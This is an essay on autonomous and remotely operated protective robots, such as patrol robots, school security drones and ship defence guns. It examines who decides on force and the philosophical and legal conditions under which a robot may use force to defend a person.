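# Automation and human oversight in robots that protect people

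## What is an autonomous protective robot?

A protective robot is a robot or drone whose task includes protecting people from attack, whether or not it can use force. Some are wheeled machines that patrol an office at night and call a guard when they find a stranger. Others are drones that can spray or ram a gunman, or guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. Some do almost nothing without a person at the controls, while a few can go from detection to firing by themselves. Autonomy here means the ability to carry out a function, such as detecting a threat or applying force, without human action at that moment.

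Many protective robots carry no weapon. The armed ones in civilian use mostly use less-lethal force, which is meant to stop a person without killing them, such as pepper gel (a thick form of pepper spray) or an electric shock. This force can still injure or kill, so "non-lethal", the term manufacturers and reporters often use, is too strong.

### Defending a person

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) defines "robot self-defence" as force that a robot uses to protect someone in its care against an immediate physical threat from an attacker, when the person cannot safely get away. Whether such force is permissible depends on further conditions, including whether anything milder would stop the attack.

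The name is a little misleading, because the "self" is the victim and not the robot. Cooney and colleagues exclude a robot that defends only itself, because people can repair or replace it. Their definition covers only defending a person, although the dictionary entry they start from also includes defending one's property. So a robot that pepper-sprays a burglar who is leaving with a television falls outside the definition, and so does one that shocks a teenager for kicking it. In practice, a single patrol robot may guard the people in a building, the building's contents and itself. A designer who arms it to protect the people has to stop it from using the weapon to protect property or itself.

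Such a robot could also use milder options than force. Cooney and colleagues list messaging the police, sounding a siren, recording the crime, distracting or negotiating with the attacker, and getting in the way. They mostly consider machines with another main job, such as a care robot or self-driving car that happens to be nearby late at night, or a smart home that opens a door for the victim and raises a barrier against the pursuer. They checked the first 50 results from each of three databases and found no paper on self-defence as a secondary duty of robots like these.

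The definition does not specify whether a person or the machine makes the decision. It covers both a drone that a pilot steers into a gunman and a machine that fires with nobody watching.

### Who does what in existing systems

Protecting someone involves five functions: detecting that something is happening, identifying who is attacking whom, deciding to use force, applying it, and stopping once the threat ends or turns out not to be real. A person or a machine can perform each function, and most real systems use both. Calling a robot "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without specifying which functions it performs alone.

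Patrol robots mainly automate detection. According to Cooney and colleagues, as of 2023 the Cobalt robot patrolled office buildings and alerted a human when it found an open window or a person in a restricted area. A robot from the US company Knightscope could detect nearby mobile-phone use and scan licence plates. A few designs went beyond detection. The Japanese company Secom built robots that can emit smoke, and AnBot, a Chinese robot trialled at an airport, can incapacitate a person with a stun gun.

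Police drones mostly watch and report as well. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* (January 2026) describes programmes in which US police forces keep drones at sites around a community. Specialised operators launch them from a command centre when a call comes in, so a camera often arrives before any officer. The guide describes automatic dispatch, with no person involved in the launch, as the next step. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington DC rules out arming its drones, even with less-lethal weapons, in its *Frequently Asked Questions About MPD's Drones Policy*.

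Brecourt Solutions, a US company, already sells an indoor drone that launches automatically from a charging station. The company says the drone can begin its launch 0.2 seconds after detecting an event, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* (November 2026). A human operator then does most of the flying, with help from onboard sensors. The company is also developing an attachment that would release tiny magnets into an attacker's gun to jam it, and hopes to sell it by the end of 2027. No independent test has yet confirmed that the attachment works.

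Sentry guns are military equipment. The best-known is South Korea's SGR-A1, which a Samsung subsidiary developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It combines a machine gun on a fixed mount with cameras and software that detect approaching people. Published accounts disagree about whether it can fire without an operator's command and how much the army used it beyond trials. The nearest civilian project was Axon's Taser-carrying drone. The company halted development in 2022 after a mass resignation from its ethics board, whose members feared that the drone would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*.

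Interceptors operate with the least human involvement, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and is still carried by warships, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without further human input once the crew has switched it to automatic. Much of the newer equipment being bought is designed to stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *DroneSec Lands DOW JIATF-401 UxS Threat Intel Contract* reported in November 2026 that a US military task force had signed a three-year, $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for AI-enabled interceptors and strike drones. These interceptors protect people by destroying objects, though they can still kill by mistake, through falling debris or a misidentified aircraft. Their record is weak evidence about how a robot would perform in a corridor full of people, because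 recognising a fast object on course for a ship is a much narrower problem than telling an attacker from a victim.

The table compares an office patrol robot and a ship's missile gun with the drones at Deltona High School in Florida.

| Function | Cobalt patrol robot | Deltona school drones | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Robot | School staff, with an alert button | Radar |
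| Identifying | Person who receives the alert | Company team in Texas, using cameras and calls to staff | Software |
| Deciding on force | Robot has no weapon | Company team, which asks police for permission | Software, within the crew's settings |
| Applying force | None | Pilot, through the drone | Gun |
| Stopping | None | Pilot | Software, or a crew member who halts it |

(The common shorthand of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop describes only the rows for deciding and stopping.)

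### The school drones at Deltona

The Deltona drones are hardly autonomous. They are remotely operated, which means that a person at a distance steers the robot and decides on each use of force. They are still worth studying closely because they are civilian and armed, and their operators have already had to decide how long to wait for permission.

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes the drones and runs them under the name Campus Guardian Angel. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, traces the idea to the small drones that Russian and Ukrainian forces use against each other and to the 2022 school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. Florida's legislature paid $557,000 for a pilot in three school districts. Deltona High, which has about 1,700 students, was the first school in the pilot. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active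 shooter* (2026) described a live demonstration there in May, in which three drones left a wall box and circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it.

The company planned 39 drones for the school. They sit in 13 boxes of three, in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym. A company representative told Tampa Bay 28 (*Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*) that the company aimed to cover a few strategic locations, not the entire school. In March 2026, *Photos* (Hartman, 2026) reported that the Florida systems should go live by the end of that month, but by May Marston was saying August. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that the Deltona system was live in October but that several other schools were not yet operational. In July, nine sites were planned: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado.

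A teacher or other staff member who sees a weapon presses a button, which alerts a team in Austin. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes the team's jobs. Pilots fly the drones, using 3-D maps that the company makes of each school in advance. A "threat tracker" finds and follows the person with the gun, and a colleague picks the best angles from the school's own cameras. Four liaisons talk to police, teachers and whoever reported the threat. A tactical commander, usually someone with hostage-rescue experience, directs them all. In Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), Bill King, the company's other founder, says people often ask whether artificial intelligence runs the drones and are reassured to hear that it does not.

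The pilots' next step depends on what the suspect is doing. If someone is walking down a corridor with a gun, the pilots can use the drone's two-way radio to talk the person into putting it down. They can then use sirens and strobe lights, followed by pepper gel. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* describes ramming, at 60 miles per hour, as a last resort. But Khristof Oborski, who directs the company's tactical operations, told Dawn that if the suspect is already shooting people, the pilots go straight to ramming or to the gel, which he calls "less lethal". The drone weighs about a kilogram, so at 60 miles per hour it carries roughly three times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90 miles per hour.

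The company aims to respond in 5 seconds, reach the shooter in 15 and incapacitate them within 60. Marston's reasoning is that most mass shootings are over in two minutes, while police typically need several minutes to arrive. These times are measured from when the alert reaches Austin, so they exclude the time a frightened teacher takes to understand what is happening and find the button. The company has practised towards these targets in drills and simulations, but nobody has used the drones in a real shooting.

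The rule about who may authorise force has changed. *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Marston treated the question of who takes responsibility for using the drones' weapons as unsettled. That November, The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise any force against a shooter. By October 2026, in Roebuck's report, Marston was saying that the company will ask police for permission but will not wait for it in an emergency. An officer who is running towards gunfire may not answer, and a pilot who waits could use up the whole 60 seconds. But the drones exist for emergencies, so not waiting for permission will probably be the norm. In practice, the decision to hurt someone would then pass from a sworn officer to private employees more than a thousand miles away, who know the scene mainly through cameras and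 phone calls.

The limits on when the drones would launch are not entirely firm either. Jacobs reports in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack* that company leaders insist the drones would activate only for an active shooter. But Marston told The Spokesman-Review's reporters that the drones, though they would not break up a schoolyard fight, could intervene if one of the students pulled a knife.

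School safety experts doubt that the plan would work in a real attack. Michael Dorn, a consultant who testifies at trials over school shootings, says in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) that it rests on assumptions that do not match how shootings unfold. Gunmen move fast, and several teachers often press their buttons at once, so the attacker may be in another part of the building by the time anyone works out the location. The drones carry lances that can break some windows, but they cannot get through a closed door unless a person opens it. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms, told The Washington Times that the Uvalde gunman was behind a locked door and that a killer can keep shooting despite distractions.

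The more worrying doubts about a machine that uses force concern identification. Curtis Lavarello, who leads the School Safety Advocacy Council, fears that a pilot might target a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter, especially after a false alarm. Kenneth Trump, who heads the consultancy National School Safety and Security Services, argues that the plan seems to assume a lone, easily recognised suspect in an otherwise empty hallway, which may not be the situation in the first moments of an attack. Marston answers that humans fly every drone, under a commander with at least ten years of hostage-rescue experience. That helps more with judgement than with visibility, since even an excellent commander has to work from what the cameras catch. The local sheriff's office has trained with the pilots at Deltona, but a reader quoted in Police1's *Can drones help police stop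 school shooters?* complained that the test videos never show "hallways full of panicked kids". The January drill that Hartman photographed took place in a Texas school that was empty for the winter break. Marston concedes that bystanders could get hurt, and in 2025 the company carried insurance of up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that people tend to overuse force when they can apply it remotely and without risk to themselves. He cites Tasers, which police often used as an extra tool rather than a substitute for guns.

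There is little independent evidence on any of this. Charles Branas, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told Straight Arrow that it is possible to test whether the drones prevent shootings, but somebody needs to fund the research. Florida plans to count violent incidents at the pilot schools, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. School shootings are so rare that the three schools will most likely have none in a year, with or without drones. The response times will be informative, but they can't show whether a drone pilot would identify the right person in a real attack.

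### A car park at night

Now take a case where nobody presses a button. An office building's patrol robot is in the car park at night. It has a camera, a loudspeaker and a canister of pepper gel. Its camera picks up two people between the parked cars, one gripping the other and raising an object that may be a knife. Nobody else is nearby. A guard elsewhere can call up the robot's video but is looking at another screen.

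The case is invented, though it resembles the main scenario in Cooney and colleagues' paper, where attacker and victim are pressed together, the attack is fast and deadly, and the victim cannot stop it, find help or get away. The paper opens with the real murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964. Over half an hour, local residents failed to hear her cries, misread them or ignored them. The paper's scenario identifies the attacker from the start, but the robot in the car park does not have that information. The object could be a phone or a bunch of keys, and the two people could be friends fooling about. The person with the raised arm could even be a robbery victim who has caught hold of the robber and is defending herself, in which case the gel would disable the wrong person.

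If the robot waits for the guard to notice the alert, look at the picture and make sense of it, a stabbing can be over before the guard responds, and the victim may die. If the robot does not wait, it sprays someone because of an object that may be a knife, and may injure an innocent person or leave a victim blinded in front of an attacker. In either case, a siren or a shout does little harm and is worth trying at once, but it may not stop a determined attacker. Better sensors and a more attentive guard would reduce both dangers. With any given sensors and guard, though, a robot that needs more certainty before it acts will spray fewer innocent people but will also act too late for more victims, so whoever configures it has to decide how much of each risk to accept.

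## When may a robot use force to protect someone?

Suppose that the robot in the car park has identified the situation correctly. A man is holding a woman and is about to stab her, and she has done nothing to him. Whether a human or a robot may spray him depends on conditions that philosophers and lawyers worked out for human defenders. He must be liable to the harm, which means roughly that it would not violate his rights. The attack must be imminent, the force necessary and the harm proportionate. Whether a machine can recognise these conditions is a separate problem, so suppose for now that this robot can.

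### Liability

People ordinarily have a right not to be sprayed in the eyes with pepper gel, so a defender has to explain why the attacker's right doesn't rule out spraying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), an entry by Jonathan Parry and Helen Frowe, separates two kinds of explanation. In one, the person keeps the right, but respecting it would be far worse than infringing it. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an engineer diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. The good has to far exceed the harm, and many people think the harmed person is owed compensation.

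Most people think it is permissible to kill a murderous attacker to save one other person, and that the attacker has no right to complain or fight back. Saving more lives can't be the reason, since one person dies either way. The usual explanation is that the attacker is liable, meaning that in the circumstances he lacks the right that would normally protect him.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. Kimberly Ferzan holds that the person must be blameworthy for posing the threat. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it enough that the person will violate the victim's right not to be killed unless stopped, even through no fault of their own. On her view, someone whom the wind blows down a well onto a person trapped at the bottom is liable. Jeff McMahan requires moral responsibility for the threat. On his view, the falling person is not liable, but a careful driver whose car goes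 out of control is, because she chose to do something she knew was risky. Jonathan Quong holds that the driver is not liable either, because a liable person must also have treated the victim as if the victim lacked a right that she has.

An ordinary robber with a knife is liable on all of these accounts. If the man in the car park is acting under a delusion and is not responsible for what he does, Thomson's account still permits harming him, but Ferzan's and McMahan's do not make him liable. Quong and others argue that people may give their own lives extra weight, which would let the woman defend herself even against a blameless attacker, but the robot has no life of its own to weigh. Seth Lazar bases a similar permission on special duties to people close to us, but a patrol robot has no such tie to the woman, and the deluded man may work in the same building.

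If an attacker is blameless, a robot's use of force has to be justified either by Thomson's disputed view or as the lesser evil. Pepper gel could pass the lesser-evil test, because a few minutes of pain and blindness are much less bad than a stabbing, but killing the attacker to save one person could not. This is a reason to prefer less-lethal force even if the robot never misidentified anyone.

The robbery victim who has caught hold of her robber is not liable on any of these accounts, and neither are two friends fooling about. They may also defend themselves against the robot. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself. A person who reasonably fears physical harm from a robot can therefore be justified in destroying it, even when the threat is fairly minor. A robot that counts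 a blow to its own camera as proof of aggression could mistake justified self-defense for an attack.

### Imminence

An attack is imminent when it is under way or about to begin. As Zhu and colleagues summarise US law, a defender must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and force used too early or after the danger has passed is not justified. The belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Courts also consider what the defender knew about, such as earlier abuse or threats made moments before.

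If a man is holding a woman and raises a knife over her, an attack is imminent. If the man lets go and runs, the attack is over, and the robot may not spray him to help the police catch him. Two people shouting at each other do not yet justify force.

This condition is often explained by treating imminence as a sign of necessity. If an attack is an hour away, the victim can usually leave or call for help. Legal scholars dispute how reliable a sign it is. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms...*, notes that US Marine Corps training distinguishes "imminent" from "immediate". If the explanation is even partly right, a defender's speed matters. A guard who needs three seconds to draw and aim has to decide earlier than a machine that needs a fraction of a second, and in those three seconds the man may lower his arm.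 A fast robot therefore has less excuse for starting early, though it still has to allow for the time the gel takes to reach the man and affect him, which faster software does not shorten.

### Necessity

Force is necessary when no less harmful means would stop the attack. Parry and Frowe imagine a victim on a ledge who can save his life either by pushing his attacker off, which would break the attacker's leg, or by jumping, which would break his own arm. The broken arm is the smaller injury, but hardly anyone thinks he must jump. An influential explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less than the same harm to anyone else. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, applies the same reasoning to bystanders, arguing that a victim ought to break the attacker's arm rather than choose a defence that would injure a bystander less severely.

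The milder means must also be available and reasonably likely to work. A karate chop doesn't count if the defender doesn't know karate. In the encyclopedia's example, a victim can either kill the attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break his arm, with a 10% chance. Killing then seems necessary. If breaking his arm gave the victim a 70% chance, killing might not be necessary. By the same reasoning, the gel can still be necessary when a shout would rarely stop a man with a knife.

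A robot's designer settles most of its options months in advance, and defenders can be to blame for having no milder option. Parry and Frowe describe a man who expects an attack, deliberately leaves his Taser at home, and then has to shoot his attacker dead. He plausibly violates necessity, even though the gun was his only weapon at that moment. A manufacturer that arms a robot but leaves out a milder option, such as a loudspeaker, is in a similar position.

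Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's past choices count against him only when the attacker is not culpable, and that even then they just make the defence harder to justify. That may help a man who knows who is coming for him. A manufacturer is choosing for every future encounter, including those with deluded people and people who are attacking nobody, so it should fit the loudspeaker. (The argument weakens as the milder equipment gets more expensive.)

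In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) argues that culpable attackers forfeit some rights against even unnecessary force, while innocent attackers forfeit only their right against necessary force. Even if he is right, a robot could use this extra permission only by judging within seconds, and with little information, how culpable a stranger is. It would do better to assume that unnecessary force wrongs anyone, including a culpable attacker.

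### Proportionality

Defensive force must be proportionate as well as necessary, which means the harm it does must not be excessive compared with the harm it prevents. If the only way to stop a slap is to kill the attacker, the victim has to put up with the slap.

McMahan distinguishes harm to people who are liable to it from harm to everyone else. A defender may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens, but may harm a bystander only if the good achieved is much greater than that harm. Using pepper gel on an attacker is easy to justify if he has a knife, but may not be if he only shoves someone. In the car park, harm to the woman is harder to justify, because she isn't liable to any harm and the man is pressed against her, so the gel will probably hit them both. A few minutes of blindness is a small harm compared with being stabbed, but it is justified only if the gel stops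 him. If he can keep stabbing with his eyes shut, the robot has made her position worse.

McMahan also thinks that a less culpable attacker is liable to less harm. Quong disagrees. He compares a sober man who threatens to assault someone in a bar with a man who threatens the same assault while mildly drunk, because his friends secretly gave him alcohol. Quong finds it hard to believe that a defender may hurt the sober man more. He thinks the limit on defensive harm depends on how important the threatened right is. This limit would be much easier to build into a robot, because a robot can detect a knife more easily than it can tell whether an attacker has an excuse, but that doesn't show that Quong is right.

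### A defender with no life to lose

A human guard who intervenes in the car park may be stabbed, which is part of what entitles him to use force early. The robot risks only the cost of repairs. Drawing on the roboticist Ronald Arkin, Retter points out that a durable machine can wait for strong evidence of hostility before it responds. A soldier may feel he has to shoot first, but a robot can wait until someone shoots at it, or put itself between the gunman and the person it is protecting. It can also try talking and less-lethal means when a human would be afraid to.

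The principle of necessity is the same for robots as for people, but it allows robots less force. The victim on the ledge did not have to break his own arm to spare his attacker's leg, but a broken robot arm matters far less than a broken human one. If the robot can stop the man by driving at him and letting him stab its casing, then gel is unnecessary, even if a human guard in its place could justifiably have used it. This fits Quong's argument that even culpable attackers keep a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can avoid it without much sacrifice, since a machine's sacrifice is nearly always small.

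But waiting is more dangerous when the target is a person rather than the robot. In the car park, the attacker is holding a knife over the woman, so a robot that had to wait for him to strike could act only after he had stabbed her. Suppose, for illustration, that spraying gel at once stops 90 attacks out of 100, and that a shouted warning alone stops 30. If the robot shouts first and the delay cuts the gel's success rate to 80%, the shout stops 30 attacks and the gel stops 56 of the other 70, for a total of 86. Compared with spraying at once, four more people are stabbed, but 30 attackers avoid the gel. If the delay did not make the gel less effective, shouting first would stop 93 attacks and still spare those 30 attackers.

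If harm to the guilty counts for less, four stabbings are clearly worse than 30 people being sprayed in the face with gel. The comparison looks different if some of the "attackers" are friends fooling about, since they would probably stop at a shout. A warning is therefore most useful when the robot is unsure what it is seeing. Often the robot doesn't have to choose between warning people and acting quickly, because it can sound its siren while closing in and aiming.

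Robots also lack some options that humans have. A patrol robot may not be able to squeeze between two people pressed together, or to grab a wrist. If spraying is its only physical option, it doesn't help much that the robot has no need to avoid being stabbed.

### The case for arming evacuation robots

Retter argues that robots that carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield should have guns to defend themselves and their patients. The laws of war protect medical staff from attack, but because some armies attack them anyway, the First Geneva Convention lets human medics carry small arms for the same purpose. Retter assumes that the robots would decide for themselves when to shoot, based on the general trend in military technology. Her main example, the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, has a human operator, though its developers plan to make it more autonomous.

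The stronger part of her argument concerns the patient. A wounded soldier often can't run or shoot back, and has as much right to live as anyone. The Convention also requires protecting the wounded, not merely leaving them alone. So if the robot is the only thing between the soldier and an unlawful attacker, it doesn't matter that the robot has no life of its own to defend, because it would be using force to defend the soldier's.

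Retter also says that the robot may defend itself even when it is carrying nobody. She concedes that it has no interest in survival, but argues that future patients need it. She compares it with an empty ambulance, which the Convention protects because somebody will need it later. This argument is much less convincing. The ban on destroying an empty ambulance does not show that anyone may kill an attacker to save it. The future patients are unknown, they may find another rescuer, and no attack on them is about to begin. The same reasoning would allow an office patrol robot to spray a vandal so that it could still protect people next week. Cooney and colleagues use a definition of robot self-defence that rightly rules this out.

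She also limits the robot's use of force. It could defend people only against unlawful violence, so it could not shoot at enemy soldiers who come to capture it or to check that it is a medical machine. It would have to protect a wounded enemy from the robot's own side, which armies may not like. It should require a high degree of certainty, be able to communicate, and try non-lethal responses first. Until the technology meets these standards, she wants armies to keep using human medics and unarmed robots.

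The argument about patients applies in civilian life only when the person is similarly dependent on the robot. A paralysed man being moved by a care robot is in much the same position. The woman in the car park might be able to break free or find help, and if she can, the case for force is weaker.

### Spring guns and other automatic devices

Whoever programmes a robot to use force by itself decides in advance when to use it against people they will never see. Landowners once did the same with spring guns, which fired when somebody touched a wire, and the courts had to decide when the landowner was in the wrong.

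The defendant in the English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves took some of his valuable tulips. He put up no notice because he wanted to catch the culprit. In 1825 a 19-year-old named Bird climbed the wall to fetch a neighbour's stray peahen, and the gun badly wounded his leg. The court made Holbrook pay damages. Chief Justice Best called it inhuman to set such a gun without notice, since a man who hides it means to injure people rather than keep them out. Notice mattered a great deal at the time, and in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood had lost his claim.

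Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for years. In 1967, after boarding up windows and posting "no trespassing" signs, they wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v Briney* (1971). The court reasoned that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars if they had been in the bedroom themselves, because human life and safety matter more than property.

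That rule doesn't forbid protective robots, because the court did not rule out deadly force against a trespasser who endangers human life, which is the situation these robots are meant for. But the owner gains no extra permission to use force by automating. If a guard in the car park could not lawfully spray someone, the owner may not have a robot do it.

The philosopher Larry Alexander takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander (1980) imagines a satellite, known to everyone, that detects every crime, reads the criminal's state of mind, and instantly disintegrates anyone who knowingly broke the law without an excuse. It kills people even for deliberate overparking, which Alexander thinks might not be excessive. He compares the satellite to a moat, which you don't have to drain even if a burglar who can't swim announces that he will cross it tonight. Alexander regards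 such harms as prevention, not punishment, so he thinks they need not be proportionate to the wrong. For him, it is enough that the person has no right to do what triggers the harm and has had adequate notice, which makes going ahead a fair gamble.

Alexander extends the argument to a sheriff who finds 500 sunbathers trespassing on the courthouse lawn. In his view, the sheriff may set up a machine gun on the roof, tell them that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave. Alexander admits to a difficulty when a person still controls the harm after the wrong is done, because the harm then looks like that person's choice rather than the result of a gamble. He says that this objection, if it is sound, is a reason to give the task to machines instead of people.

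Nino (1986) suggests why it seems to matter that a defence is automatic. Following the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, he treats the last voluntary act before a result as its cause. With a preset hazard, that act is the thief's, so the thief causes his own death. In ordinary self-defence, it is the defender's. If only the last voluntary act mattered, a company could improve its moral position by removing the robot's pilot, since the last voluntary human act would then be the attacker's. We should be suspicious of that result, because the company chose to put the robot there and chose its rules, and a person who triggers it by waving a phone has not knowingly taken a risk.

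Alexander's argument also has a more basic problem, which Alan Goldman raised in a passage that Alexander quotes. If I warn you that I will assault you for saying anything I believe to be false, my warning does nothing to justify the assault, which needs a justification of its own. Calling the harm preventive doesn't remove the requirement of proportionality either. Quong stresses that proportionality in defence, unlike in punishment, does not depend on desert. Using a flamethrower against a slap is excessive whatever the slapper deserves, even if a sensor fires it under a large warning sign.

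Warren Quinn makes more careful use of automatic devices in "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985). He imagines machines that nobody can recall and that harm wrongdoers after the wrong is done, when the harm no longer protects anyone. Quinn argues that this harm can still be permissible, because people had a right to set up the threat for their own protection, and the right to carry it out follows from the right to make it. He uses this to defend ordinary punishment. Applied to a protective robot, though, the argument could justify too much. It could support spraying the man after he has let go of the woman and run, in order to deter others. That would be punishment, which calls for a trial rather than a robot's decision.

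Both philosophers assume devices that identify the guilty perfectly. Spring guns don't, which is why one shot Bird when he went after a peahen. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who writes about police robots, replies that a robot need not share this defect. A tripwire responds in the same way to a burglar, a child and a firefighter, whereas a robot could distinguish a threat from a mistake. If it can, that answers the oldest complaint against spring guns, and the programmer need not decide everything in advance, because the robot can check for imminence and necessity at the time. However, the programmer still has to describe those conditions in general terms before knowing the case. Alexander mentions speed bumps, which jolt reckless drivers and also the driver rushing a very ill passenger to hospital. A robot can make more exceptions than a speed bump, but only for features it can detect.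 Joh's reply also doesn't change the rule in *Katko*, under which a robot may not shoot a jar thief even if it identifies him correctly.

### Does a machine's decision violate dignity?

Some critics would object to the robot even if it sprayed only real attackers, and only when necessary. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine that decides to kill a person treats that person as a data point. The person has no one to appeal to, and no human has considered whether this particular person should die. On this view, the decision violates the person's dignity even if a human would have made the same one.

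The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on human agency and intent. It holds that what happens in a particular attack must be closely connected to what the user intended, and that it is not enough for people to have developed, deployed and switched on the weapon. It does not reject all autonomy, but it is most concerned when the targets are people, and it thinks this concern could rule out autonomous anti-personnel weapons altogether. It applies the concern to peacetime as well as war.

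A related objection is that a robot can follow a rule against spraying innocent people but can't understand why the rule matters or worry about getting it wrong. Reasons seem to matter as well as results. A judge who decided cases by tossing a coin would wrong the defendants even when the verdict happened to be correct. The robot differs from the coin in an important way, because its output depends on whether there is a knife, but nobody has looked at this man and judged that he should be hurt.

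The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replies that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to dignity. People who die under artillery fire usually have no one to appeal to either, and many human killers despise their victims. Having a human fire the weapon therefore doesn't guarantee respect, but respect may still matter where a human could provide it.

A better reply is that the woman has dignity too, and under the objection she would have to accept being stabbed so that a human can decide about her attacker. He created the emergency that leaves no human time to decide, so it would be strange if he could complain that nobody gave his case individual attention. This reply works only if there is no time. If the guard could look at the video and answer in two seconds, and the woman could safely wait that long, the guard should decide. The reply is also more convincing for pepper gel than for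 bullets, because a wrong decision about gel is usually easier to put right.

The innocent person whom the robot sprays by mistake has a stronger complaint than the attacker does. Even if a robot has no duties and so cannot violate anyone's rights, people chose to put it in the car park and decided how certain it must be before spraying. Those people have duties, and she can have a claim against them, whoever ends up taking the blame.

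A robot's operating limits should start from the rights of the people it might harm. Many people think it is wrong to use someone as a mere means, for instance by shoving a bystander into the knife's path to save the woman. This wrong can't lie entirely in the shover's attitude, because then a robot with no attitudes could shove the bystander and do nothing wrong. The bystander has a right not to be used as a shield, whether a person or a robot does the shoving.

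### How this differs from the trolley problem

The trolley problem often comes up in discussions of self-driving cars. Cooney and colleagues argue that it differs from the similar choice facing a robot that must either hurt one person or let another be hurt, because nobody in the trolley problem is attacking anyone. In the version they use, the five people are standing where they shouldn't be and the one is where he should be, but standing in the wrong place is very different from trying to kill somebody.

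Defending one victim against one attacker can be permissible because the attacker is liable to defensive force, whereas diverting a trolley to kill one person and save one other would be wrong because neither death is the lesser evil. If five men attack one woman, counting lives as in the trolley problem would favour the men. Cooney and colleagues think that a larger gang makes it more important to help her. Most philosophers of self-defence would agree, although some look for a limit on how many attackers a defender may kill to save one person.

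The outcomes are also less certain than in the trolley problem, where everyone knows what the trolley will do. A robot may be too weak to stop the man, or may hurt him more than he would have hurt the woman. On the other hand, Cooney and colleagues point out that fights are common, while drivers almost never have to choose whom to run over. They cite one study in which about 80% of children aged 7 to 15 had witnessed a fight.

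Doing nothing also has different effects in the two cases, because it spares the person who has followed the rules in their version of the trolley problem but leaves the woman in the car park unprotected from a man who is breaking them. She may even be there because of the robot, if the building's owner has told her that the car park is guarded.

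## What does automation gain, and what errors does it bring?

Whether the car park's owner should let the robot spray without waiting for the guard depends on how much that would help and how often the robot would misjudge the situation.

Most claims about the gains from automation come from people writing about military robots. They usually mention speed, constant attention, fewer human defenders in danger, freedom from fear and anger, and the ability of one person to cover many machines. Several of these gains don't require the robot to make decisions about using force. For example, a remotely operated drone keeps its pilot out of danger as well as an autonomous one would.

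### Speed

Speed is the best argument for letting a machine fire by itself, at least when it is shooting at missiles. Edwards, then a British air force officer, argued in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems* (2013) that an uncrewed aircraft has to react within milliseconds to survive a supersonic missile. Remote control of aircraft commonly adds a delay of 1 to 5 seconds. A ship's crew avoid that delay because their gun is on board, but they still need time to notice a radar track, make sense of it and press a button. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers nearly 700 metres a second. The Phalanx gun is effective only over roughly the last mile of the missile's approach, which leaves it a little over two seconds to hit such a missile. An officer who took two seconds to approve the shot would use up nearly all of that time, so the crew have to decide earlier, when they choose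 whether to switch the gun to automatic.

Attacks by people on people are slower. The FBI studied 160 active-shooter incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and could establish how long 63 of them lasted. Of those 63, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two. At least 107 of the 160 ended before police arrived and could confront the shooter.

These figures are a much stronger reason to have a defender in the building already than to let it decide on force by itself. The company behind the Deltona drones aims to incapacitate a gunman within 60 seconds, so a pilot who takes three seconds to confirm the target uses a twentieth of that time. Most of the minute goes to reaching and stopping the gunman. Software that spotted the gun and launched the drone would probably save more time than software that chose the target, and it would leave the decision about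 force with the pilot.

In the car park the decision matters more, because the robot is already a few metres away. A guard who has to turn to his screen and make sense of it may need ten seconds to decide, while a guard who is already watching may need only one second. So the time the owner saves by automating the decision depends mostly on whether a person is ready to make it. The time saved is fairly easy to measure with actors and a stopwatch, but the number of injuries it prevents is much harder to measure.

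### Constant attention

Robots do not sleep or get bored. Edwards compares staffing a round-the-clock observation post with three people on eight-hour shifts to using a single robot. (If each person works a 40-hour week with no holidays, the post needs more than four people.) The robot needs maintenance, but it can still watch for more hours than a person, and this advantage doesn't depend on any theory of machine judgement.

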